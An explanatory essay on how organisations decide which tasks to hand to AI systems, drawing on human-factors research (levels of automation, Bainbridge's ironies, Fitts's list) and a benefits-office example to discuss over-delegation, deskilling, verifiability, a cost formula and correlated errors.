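# Deciding which tasks to delegate to AI systems: criteria, over-delegation and the loss of human skill

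## What does it mean to delegate a task to an AI system?

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it work and some authority over how to do it. Hospitals, software firms, public offices and private individuals now constantly decide whether to delegate, usually one task at a time. They can make the mistake of handing over work they should have kept, or of keeping work that a system would have done better. Much of the vocabulary for delegation comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which developed through work with pilots, ship crews and plant operators. More recently, medical educators have added terms for what happens to the skills of people who delegate.

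Suppose a man who has lost his job claims help with his rent. A caseworker at the benefits office has to establish his income and rent, apply the rules, decide, and send a letter. An AI system could gather the facts from his payslips, tenancy agreement and earlier claims onto one page. It could also recommend an outcome, such as £400 a month, which the caseworker may reject. It could decide subject to her veto, so that the letter goes out in two days unless she stops it. Or it could decide alone, with nobody at the office looking at the claim unless the man appeals.

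The system gives *assistance* when it finds facts, drafts or recommends, while the caseworker does the task and decides. When the system decides, the office has *delegated* the decision, even if a person can veto it. A person can check delegated work, and often should, but the work is still delegated. The distinction is less clear in practice. Finding the facts is itself a task, so a caseworker who never opens the payslips has delegated that task, even if she still makes the decision. A caseworker who approves every recommendation within seconds still formally decides, but has arguably delegated the decision too.

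A task is also only part of a job. The caseworker decides claims, but she also interviews applicants, explains refusals and trains new colleagues. The office can hand over the decisions and keep the caseworker, but it should not expect the rest of her job to stay the same. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A caseworker who used to decide claims, for example, may now have to monitor the system that decides them.

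According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), delegating a task means transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing the work and passing some of it on. The paper also says the person delegating must assess the risk, match the task to the system's abilities and monitor the work. Authority clearly passes to the system, but it is less clear that accountability does. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) holds that a surgeon who acts on a flawed AI treatment plan remains responsible for it. It seems safer to define delegation by the authority that passes to the system, and to treat the question of who answers for the result separately.

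How much authority a user hands to an AI system depends a good deal on the instruction. Someone who tells an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions, such as editing files, as well as answering questions) to fix a piece of code has not said how, so the agent interprets the request and chooses what to do and how to report it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) note in *Babysitting AI Agents* that it can depart from the user's expectations at each of these points. The question is pressing in late 2026 because agents now carry out long tasks with many steps. People who until recently took advice from AI systems and did the work themselves are handing over the work too, along with much of the discretion over how to do it.

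### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of how far a machine has taken over comes from research on remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten ways of dividing a decision between an operator and a computer. The wording has changed slightly since then. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman and colleagues used in 2000 and applies it to the rent claim.

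| Level | Division of the decision | The rent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help | The caseworker reads the file and decides |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The system shows every outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The system leaves two or three plausible outcomes |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The system recommends £400 a month |
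| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The caseworker clicks "approve" and the system pays |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The system pays in two days unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The system pays and notifies the caseworker |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | The caseworker can look the decision up |
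| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to | The system notifies her of the cases it selects |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The caseworker has no part in the claim |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for distinguishing assistance from delegation. If the caseworker falls ill, nothing happens to the claim at level 5, but at level 6 the money goes out. Above level 6, the system already has the authority to act, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told afterwards. That difference matters because people cannot correct a decision they do not know about.

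A single scale of this sort misses delegated work that comes before the decision. Suppose a system gathers every document for the claim but offers no view on the outcome. The scale places it at level 1, alongside having no system, although it may have taken over most of the hours people used to spend on the claim. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by dividing work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

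A task can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. One benefits office might let a system fetch payroll records and calculate the applicant's average income, leave the decision entirely to a caseworker, and then let the system issue the letter and the payment. A second office might have clerks type in paper forms, let the system decide, and have the clerks make the payment by hand. Asking which office is "more automated" is not very useful, because they automate different stages. Vaishya and Vaish note that in surgery, a navigation system can show a surgeon where an implant is, whereas an AI system may indicate where it should be. The AI system therefore takes part in the decision rather than only supplying information.

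Automating the early stages of a task can do harm even when a person still makes the decision. If the system leaves a payslip out of its summary, the caseworker has full authority over the decision but will still get it wrong unless she has some reason to go back to the file.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

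As an example of misuse, Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in Automation* how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit the machines could have brought.

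Parasuraman and Riley found that disuse commonly results from false alarms, so what looks like stubbornness in operators can be a reasonable response. Imagine (the numbers are invented) that 10 in every 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that a system flags 9 of those 10 but also flags one honest claim in ten. It will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A caseworker who investigates them all will find an honest applicant eleven times out of twelve, and may well soon stop investigating. The system's designers could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the system would then miss more fraud. Parasuraman and Riley identified a mistake in how designers set that trade-off, which is that they don't consider the base rate, meaning how common the thing being looked for is.

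Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to two errors in choosing what to delegate. *Over-delegation* is handing over more tasks, or more authority over a task, than the system's reliability, the available checks or the need for human skill justify. *Under-delegation* is keeping a task with people when handing it over would give better results at acceptable risk. Both errors occur, sometimes in the same workplace. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) concluded from earlier research that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too heavily. Correcting one error can therefore cause the other. For example, telling caseworkers to trust the system more helps only if they currently trust it too little.

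Two properties of a task affect how much authority is too much to give an AI system. *Verifiability* is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether the task was done correctly. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs at the high end and open-ended research at the low end. *Reversibility* is how fully someone can undo the task's effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it to someone outside the organisation is not.

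Over-delegation corresponds only roughly to misuse because it also depends on which skills people need to have. Suppose the system decides rent claims almost without error, and the caseworkers trust it exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. Nobody is misusing the system, but the office may still have delegated too much if it needs people who can hear appeals and they can learn that work only by deciding claims.

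Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. For example, a manager might automate whatever the software handles well and leave the caseworker with the odd cases and a screen of automatic decisions to watch. Parasuraman and Riley describe the operator's roles in such a design as "by-products of the automation". The caseworker may stop checking the decisions after seeing hundreds of correct ones, or stop responding to alarms after seeing too many false ones.

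### Effects on the person who hands work over

*Automation complacency* means that people monitor an automated system too little because they assume it works. The caseworker no longer opens the daily list of automatic decisions, because she found nothing wrong in it for months.

*Automation bias* is giving a system's output more weight than other evidence. It concerns judgement more than attention. Greengrass (2026) describes two common forms in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice when their own judgement would have been correct. For example, the caseworker refuses a claim because the system reports a high income, although the payslip on her desk shows a low one. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert. For example, the caseworker pays a fraudulent claim that the system did not flag.

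Many of these effects stem from *cognitive offloading*, the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work that a task requires. In *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) note that offloading rote tasks can free a learner's working memory for harder ones, but they are concerned about offloading complex work such as clinical reasoning. Greengrass distinguishes two kinds of offloading. A doctor may let a system recall or rank the possible diagnoses and still judge whether the ranking is good. In what he calls metacognitive offloading, the doctor stops making that judgement too.

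Abdulnour and colleagues separate three kinds of damage to skill, and the terms carry over to work outside medicine:

- *Deskilling* is a practised person's loss of an ability through lack of use. After two years of accepting the system's figures, an experienced caseworker can no longer work out a self-employed applicant's income by herself.
- *Never-skilling* is a beginner's failure to acquire an ability because the system does the work that would have taught it. Vaishya and Vaish imagine a trainee surgeon whose AI system immediately classifies each fracture and recommends how to fix it. The trainee may become very good at verifying an answer without learning how to produce one.
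- *Mis-skilling* is learning a system's errors as if they were correct. A new caseworker picks up from the software that student loans count in full as income, which under her office's rules they do not, and goes on counting them after someone has corrected the software.

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) describes two other outcomes alongside these three kinds of loss. In augmentation, the system takes over low-level work and the doctor has more attention for difficult judgements. In restructuring, the core of the doctor's skill moves from memorising towards checking and overseeing what the system produces. Whether a given change counts as deskilling or restructuring depends partly on whether anyone still needs the old skill, and few people now need a clerk to be fast at long division.

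Testing whether someone has lost a skill requires measuring their *unaided performance*, which is how well they do the task without the system. Results achieved with the system are not enough, because a caseworker who gets 95 claims in 100 right may owe that to her own ability or to the software. Medical writers call a test of unaided performance an "AI-off" test. In the version that Vaishya and Vaish propose, trainees form their own diagnosis and treatment plan before they see the system's recommendation. A benefits office could do something similar by giving its caseworkers fifty claims with the software switched off. It would also need scores from before the software arrived, or from a comparable group that never used it, because a low score alone cannot show whether a caseworker lost the skill or never had it.

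## Should each task go to whoever does it better?

The oldest rule for dividing work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. The benefits office could measure how accurately the caseworker and the system each calculate income, spot fraud and write letters, then assign each task to the more accurate one. This rule is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out a lot.

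### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a report on air navigation and traffic control, which Fitts edited. It contained eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. This Fitts list is also called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The table paraphrases the version that de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

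| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
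| Inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from examples) | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues treated both people and machines as devices that take in information, process it and act on it, so they could compare the two on the same terms. The resulting list is easy to understand and apply. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that designers still used the list, or variants of it, more than any other method for dividing work between people and machines.

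De Winter and Dodou defend the list because they think it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that people automate a task when a machine does it better and otherwise see little point. But they defend it as a scientific theory that explains which tasks people have already automated, not as a guide for engineers. Even if they are right, a benefits office cannot work out what it ought to automate from a description of what organisations do automate.

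Parts of the left-hand column are also out of date. Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. De Winter and Dodou acknowledged that by 2011 machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that computers could beat people in some conditions at chess, lip-reading and recognising faces. They still expected improvising and seeing the bigger picture to remain human tasks, but AI agents have since taken over some of that work.

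By 1962, Fitts described his attempt at a list as "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to perform it as well or better. On this view, the human strengths on his list are the functions that nobody yet knows how to mechanise.

This seems to count more against the list than against the rule behind it. An office can repeat the comparison whenever it gets a new system. Retraining and redeploying staff every time the result changes will be harder, but that difficulty in applying the rule doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

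### The substitution myth

Suppose the office repeats the comparison and finds that the system now calculates applicants' income more accurately than the caseworker. According to the rule, the office should hand over the calculation and leave the rest of her job as it was. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods argue that this cannot work, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Sarter and colleagues introduced the term *substitution myth* in 1997 for the belief that a machine can replace one part of the work without changing the rest.

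Testing whether a caseworker or an AI system calculates income more accurately would not show how delegating the task changes the rest of her work. A caseworker who adds up payslips by hand may notice that the applicant's hours have fallen every month since spring. She asks him why, learns that he is ill, and tells him about another benefit. If the system adds up the payslips, she gets a correct total but has no reason to read them. She also now has to scan documents in a format the system can read, sort out the ones it rejects, and explain to applicants a figure that she did not calculate.

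Dekker and Woods propose asking instead how to make people and automation get along. De Winter and Dodou object that theories of this kind are hard to test and give no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function. They have a point, since the office still has to decide. But Dekker and Woods give it good reason to switch to comparing the whole job, including the interviews and the explanations, with and without the system.

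### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known account of the work that automation leaves to people is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The paper uses "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony more bluntly as a solution that makes the problem bigger, and extends the idea to training, procedures and design.

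According to Bainbridge, designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and those errors can become a major source of trouble in running the plant. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

One of these leftover tasks is taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator may lose this skill after watching a machine for long enough. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running, because something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

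An operator who takes over from an automated system needs knowledge as well as manual skill. Bainbridge argued that people develop a working knowledge of a plant only by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The operator also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for that.

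People are bad at watching a display on which very little happens, so an operator asked only to watch, and to call a supervisor if something looks wrong, may miss it. The supervisor will be out of practice too. Bainbridge thought the more serious difficulty was that the plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It can decide faster than she can and take more factors into account, so she cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why it should be adequate for approving them.

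That last argument is probably too strong as a general claim, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. For example, someone who can't solve a crossword can often check a completed one. The argument is strongest for tasks with low verifiability, where the only way to check a decision is to make it again.

The remedies Bainbridge considered also have ironies. If operators must be able to follow the computer's decisions, it has to work in a way and at a speed that people can follow, which may be less efficient. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so a plant that trains operators to follow instructions still depends on them to work out what to do when no instruction applies. Because a reliable system gives its operators little practice, the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge agreed with earlier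 writers that giving people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", because this approach did not address how the two would work together or how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation.

A good part of this argument depends on someone having to step in quickly, as in a control room, so it applies less to work that can wait. Bainbridge accepted that a plant should shut down automatically if doing so is easy and cheap, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. A benefits office can usually leave a difficult claim until the next day. But its caseworkers can still end up with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, and they too learn the work by doing it.

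### Can AI take the simple cases?

A popular version of the rule in medicine is to give AI the routine cases and doctors the difficult ones. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue against it in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. They say AI tools perform reliably only on common presentations that are well represented in their training data, and fail on rare, atypical ones. Automating the routine work therefore leaves doctors with only the most challenging diagnoses. They also expect doctors to lose their expertise quickly under this arrangement, although their perspective article does not measure any such loss.

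Another weakness of the plan is that someone must identify the simple cases before anyone has diagnosed them. Most headaches are harmless, but a few come from bleeding in the brain. Classifying a patient's headache as simple in effect rules out a bleed, which may be the hardest part of the diagnosis. If a doctor sorts the cases, she has to assess every patient and saves much less time. If the system sorts them, the hospital has delegated a difficult judgement while believing that it delegated only easy ones.

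Toma and Yusupov suggest adding software that flags patients whose features differ substantially from those in the training data. This should help with patients who look unusual, but it is less likely to help a patient who has a rare disease and looks entirely typical.

Using AI to decide who does a task can work, at least when there is some protection against its mistakes. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) discusses the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, in which an AI system helped detect cancers and decide whether one radiologist or two should read each examination. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. The AI-supported arrangement cut the reading workload by 44.3 per cent with a similar rate of cancer detection. A later follow-up found that it caught a larger share of the cancers (higher sensitivity) and cleared as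 large a share of healthy women (no loss of specificity). A radiologist still read every examination, so a sorting error could at most deprive a woman of a second reading.

### Pairing a person with a system

An organisation can have a person and an AI system work on the same case instead of dividing the cases between them, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on such combinations. According to Heydari's summary, people with AI did substantially better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The results varied considerably from task to task.

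Both findings can hold at once. Suppose that out of 100 claims, each to be approved or refused, the system alone gets 90 right and the caseworker alone gets 80 right. When they work together, the caseworker sees the system's recommendations and overrides 20 of them. Six of her overrides correct the system's errors, and the other 14 overturn correct recommendations. Together they get 90 + 6 − 14 = 82 claims right, more than the caseworker alone but fewer than the system alone. To beat the system, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides.

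Explanations from the system may not help a caseworker choose which recommendations to override. Heydari cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. The type of task may matter too. A caseworker has to either approve or refuse, but when writing a letter she can keep the system's first paragraph and rewrite its second.

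Even if a caseworker and an AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, the office may still have reasons to keep the caseworker. If caseworkers currently decide every claim alone, pairing them with the AI would still be an improvement. The office may also not know in advance which of the two is better at a new kind of claim. And it may want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, since Bainbridge observed that the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human component. But an office that adds a human check purely to raise accuracy should test whether it does.

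The caseworker's overrides would help more if she knew where the system was likely to be wrong. A 2023 experiment shows what can happen when people use AI on a task it handles badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then a leading language model. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster when developing ideas for new products. The newspaper also reports that they were 19 per cent less likely than the others to reach the correct answer on a client's business problem that lay outside the model's strengths.

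Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, so this experiment is now a poor guide to which tasks AI does badly. Finding the limit of what AI does well is probably still a problem, because each new model moves it. A consultant who learned from experience where GPT-4 failed would have had to learn again with its successors.

Asking another AI system may not reveal whether an answer is right either. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which Hong and colleagues gave five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same brain scan to interpret. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. When each model graded all five answers, the models disagreed about what the scan showed. One scan does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to be cautious about using one model to find another's errors.

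### Comparative advantage

Even if the system is better than the caseworker at everything, it should not necessarily do everything. The economist David Ricardo made the equivalent point about trade between countries in 1817. The choice should depend on *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it would give up less other work to do that task than anyone else would.

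Suppose the office has two tasks, deciding claims and writing reports for appeals, and the system and the caseworker do each equally well but at different speeds.

| | Claims per hour | Reports per hour | Claims given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Caseworker | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The system is faster than the caseworker at both writing reports and deciding claims. Each works eight hours a day, and the office needs 16 reports a day. If the system writes the reports, it spends four hours on them and decides 40 claims in the other four, while the caseworker decides 8, for a total of 48. If the caseworker spends her whole day writing the reports, the system decides 80 claims. The office therefore decides 32 more claims a day when the caseworker writes the reports, even though she writes them more slowly than the system.

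The example works only because the system's hours are limited. Suppose the office can run a second copy for £5 an hour. That copy would write all 16 reports in four hours, so the caseworker's eight hours of report writing would save the office £20, or £2.50 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in reports, but the office would lose money by paying her a normal wage to write them. Comparative advantage therefore protects human work only to the extent that AI capacity is scarce or expensive.

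The figures in the table will also change, even if the software doesn't. A caseworker who only writes reports will probably become slower at deciding claims, and her reports may get worse if they depend on knowing how claims work. Heydari simulated a workflow in which human review was scarce and both people and AI developed their abilities through it. Assigning reviews according to how those abilities developed produced more, net of costs, than the best schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the gain. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about learning.

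An office that wants to reassign work in this way can be misled if it measures only the difference between people's performance with and without AI. In an example of Heydari's, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while people's unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of using AI appears to have risen from 10 points to 15, although the work has got worse.

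## Which features of a task make it safe to hand over?

A system that calculates income more accurately than the caseworker will still get some claims wrong. How much that matters depends on the task, because some mistakes are easy to find and correct, while nobody notices others until a family has lost its home.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind list eleven features of a task that should affect whether and how someone delegates it. The table illustrates each with invented tasks from the benefits office.

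| Feature | Easier to hand over | Harder to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how bad a failure would be | Booking an interview room | Stopping a family's rent payments |
| Reversibility: how far someone can undo the effects | Flagging a record as a duplicate | Deleting the record |
| Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result | Adding up four payslips | Finding out why claims rose last year |
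| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of preference | Checking a date of birth | Designing a leaflet |
| Uncertainty: how unclear the inputs or the outcome are | A salaried applicant with full records | An applicant whose papers contradict each other |
| Contextuality: how much background the task needs, and how sensitive it is | Translating a standard letter | Advising a family with a long history at the office |
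| Complexity: how many steps and how much reasoning | Looking up a rate | Working out income from two years of business accounts |
| Duration: how long the task runs | Reading one form | Following a case for six weeks |
| Cost: what it takes to run the system | Summarising one file | Summarising every file since 1990 |
| Resource requirements: the tools, data and skills needed | The text of one letter | Payroll records and the payment system |
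| Constraints: legal, ethical and operational limits | Formatting a report | Refusing a claim under benefits law |

How critical a task is and how easily it can be reversed largely determine how much harm a mistake does. Tomašev and colleagues would give a system standing permission to do routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only while the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If a task goes wrong halfway, software can reassign it by itself if it is reversible, but should stop or call a person if it is critical and irreversible.

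*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, has a shorter list of five criteria. It ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". An office that underpays someone by £50 and makes it up the following week has lost only a little staff time. But this works only if somebody notices the error soon enough, because an office that could have paid missing rent in March cannot undo an eviction in April.

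How easily an answer can be verified affects how much checking the office has to do, and sometimes whether delegating is worthwhile. If checking an answer takes as long as producing it, the office saves almost nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also requires the check to be independent of the model that did the work. A system that missed a payslip when writing a summary may well miss it again when rereading that summary.

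When a task is subjective, the standard depends on someone's preferences. The office can write down what counts as a correct date of birth, but for a leaflet the manager has to look at drafts and say what she wants. The leaflet can still be low-risk, because she can tell at a glance whether she likes it and can throw it away. A recommendation can be harder to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, included a task in which the agent compared three internship offers on salary, commute, remote working and projects. The recommendation was reversible because the student could ignore it, but a student who followed it would be relying on the agent's reading of her preferences.

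Uncertainty affects the kind of supervision a task needs. When cases are predictable, the office can decide in advance when a caseworker will review them. When they are not, Tomašev and colleagues want the system to hand a case back as soon as something unexpected turns up. That depends on the system recognising the unexpected, and they note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

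If the office gives the system more details about a family's debts and illnesses, the advice is likely to be better, but the office also exposes more private information. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that tasks low in contextuality, meaning those that need little context, can go to less trusted systems.

The remaining features matter mostly because they affect the ones above. A system has more chances to go wrong on a long or complex task, and its mistakes are harder to trace. Cost and resource requirements affect whether delegation is worthwhile and what access the system needs. Legal constraints can rule out delegation even when it seems attractive in every other respect.

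*Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes two criteria that are missing from the DeepMind list. The first is whether a competent person has time to review each decision before it must be made. If not, the only options are to let the system act without approval or not to automate the task. The second is whether an adversary can manipulate the system's input. Applicants supply the payslips, and a few have a reason to forge them. Once someone has learned which forgeries the system accepts, the error rate that the office measured on genuine documents is a poor guide.

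### Splitting work until someone can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting it until each part suits an available check, such as an automated test. They call this "contract-first decomposition".

A decision on a rent claim is hard to check without making it again, but some of the steps behind it are easy to check. The office could have the system copy the figures from the payslips, add them up and look up the rate. A clerk can then compare the figures with the originals, confirm the total with a calculator and find the rate in a table. The only question left might be whether a woman who stays at the applicant's flat four nights a week counts as his partner, and the caseworker would decide that. Splitting the task is useful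 even though this part is still hard to check, because it separates the judgement from the arithmetic.

The caseworker could try to split the judgement too. The system might count the nights and look for shared bills, and she could check both. But she would still have to decide whether these facts amount to living together, and dividing the task further would not settle that question.

The whole can also be wrong even when every part is correct. For example, every figure on the summary may match its payslip, but one payslip may be missing. Tomašev and colleagues raise the related problem that malicious users can split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces to hide its purpose. Small errors also accumulate. If each of a claim's ten parts is right 99 times in 100 after checking, about one claim in ten will contain an error, assuming the errors are independent.

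Splitting a task adds work, because someone has to define the parts, check them and put them back together. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable, unimportant tasks this overhead can exceed the value of the work. Splitting can also remove information, since a clerk who checks one figure at a time probably won't notice that a man's hours are falling.

The DeepMind paper is a proposal without experiments, so it gives no evidence of how well splitting works in practice. *DelegateEval* (2026) has since used the principle in a method for evaluating platforms that host AI agents. One of the method's criteria is whether each task yields a result that someone can verify independently. The method does not test whether offices that split their work this way get better results.

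### A simple rule

The main features can go into a short calculation. Suppose the office can either have a caseworker decide a claim by hand or have the system decide it and a person check the result. The average cost of each claim is then:

Done by hand: H + hL

Handed over with a check: A + v + e(1 − d)L

H is the cost of the caseworker's time, and h is the share of claims she gets wrong. L is the loss from each error that nobody catches, so her errors cost hL per claim on average. A is the cost of running the system, v is the cost of the check, and e is the share of claims the system gets wrong. The checker catches a share d of those errors, so the rest cost e(1 − d)L per claim on average.

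L should include the applicant's losses as well as the office's. Otherwise the office could understate the harm of delegation by leaving out the people who suffer from its mistakes.

Suppose the caseworker's time costs £40 a claim and she gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, while the system costs £1 a claim and gets 5 per cent wrong, and a check costs £8.

| Loss per uncaught error | By hand | Handed over, check catches 80% | Handed over, check catches 40% |
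|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £240 | £109 | £309 |
| £500 | £50 | £14 | £24 |

When an error costs £10,000, the choice depends on how many of the system's errors the checker catches. Delegating costs less than half as much as working by hand if she catches 80 per cent of them, but it costs more if she catches only 40 per cent. The two options cost the same when 9 + 500(1 − d) = 240, so d, the share she catches, is about 54 per cent. Automation complacency is a good reason not to assume that reviewers catch that many.

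When an error costs £500, delegation is cheaper at both catch rates. With these numbers, it is cheaper whenever an error costs less than about £1,030, even if the checker catches nothing, because the saving in the caseworker's time outweighs the cost of the extra errors. However large the loss from an error, the required catch rate never rises above 60 per cent, because at that rate two of the system's five errors in every hundred claims get through, which is as many as the caseworker makes.

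The office can also use the rule to decide whether to pay for the check at all. Checking prevents losses of edL per claim, so it is worth doing when v is less than edL. For a £500 error and a 40 per cent catch rate, the office spends £8 per claim to prevent £10 of losses, which is barely worthwhile.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the caseworker, because somebody checks the system's work but not hers. Suppose a colleague also checks her claims, at the same £8 each, and catches 80 per cent of her errors. When an error costs £10,000, her work costs 40 + 8 + 40 = £88 a claim, less than the £109 for the system. Much of the apparent benefit of using AI therefore came from the checking. When an error costs £500, the checked caseworker costs £50 a claim and the system £14, so the office should still delegate.

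### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, so it cannot distinguish scattered errors from *correlated errors*, which occur together because they have a common cause. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a month and gets 50 wrong. If many caseworkers make those mistakes for different reasons, the errors will affect all sorts of applicants. But if one system handles every claim and misreads the regulation on student loans, it may get the claims of all 50 students who applied wrong. The formula gives the same average in both cases, even though students bear all the harm in the second. The office could also check hundreds of other people's claims without finding an error.

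However, correlated errors are easier to correct. Once the office finds the mistake about student loans, it can fix the software and reopen every affected claim, whereas it would have to find 50 separate misunderstandings one at a time.

Using more copies of the same model as a check may add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) combined the forecasts of ten agents that ran the same model. Because the agents tended to be right or wrong together, the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their combined forecasts were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that adding agents either helped or did harm.

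Models from different developers may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, and GPT-4o is now old.

Such figures can also be hard to interpret. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, even if they have nothing else in common. Forecasts seem especially prone to this, since every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. An office choosing a second model as a checker doesn't need to know why the errors coincide, though, because a model that fails on the same claims as the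 first is a poor check on them whatever the reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more practical measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The office could calculate this from old claims whose correct outcome it knows.

The same problem can arise between organisations. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. When one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, another may hire her, but if every employer uses the same software, they may all reject her for the same bad reason. No employer would see this in its own calculation of L.

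Irreversible harm is another difficulty for the rule. It treats a one in 10,000 chance of losing £10 million the same as a certain loss of £1,000, although the larger loss might close the office. Applying it also means putting a price on every harm, including an eviction or a death.

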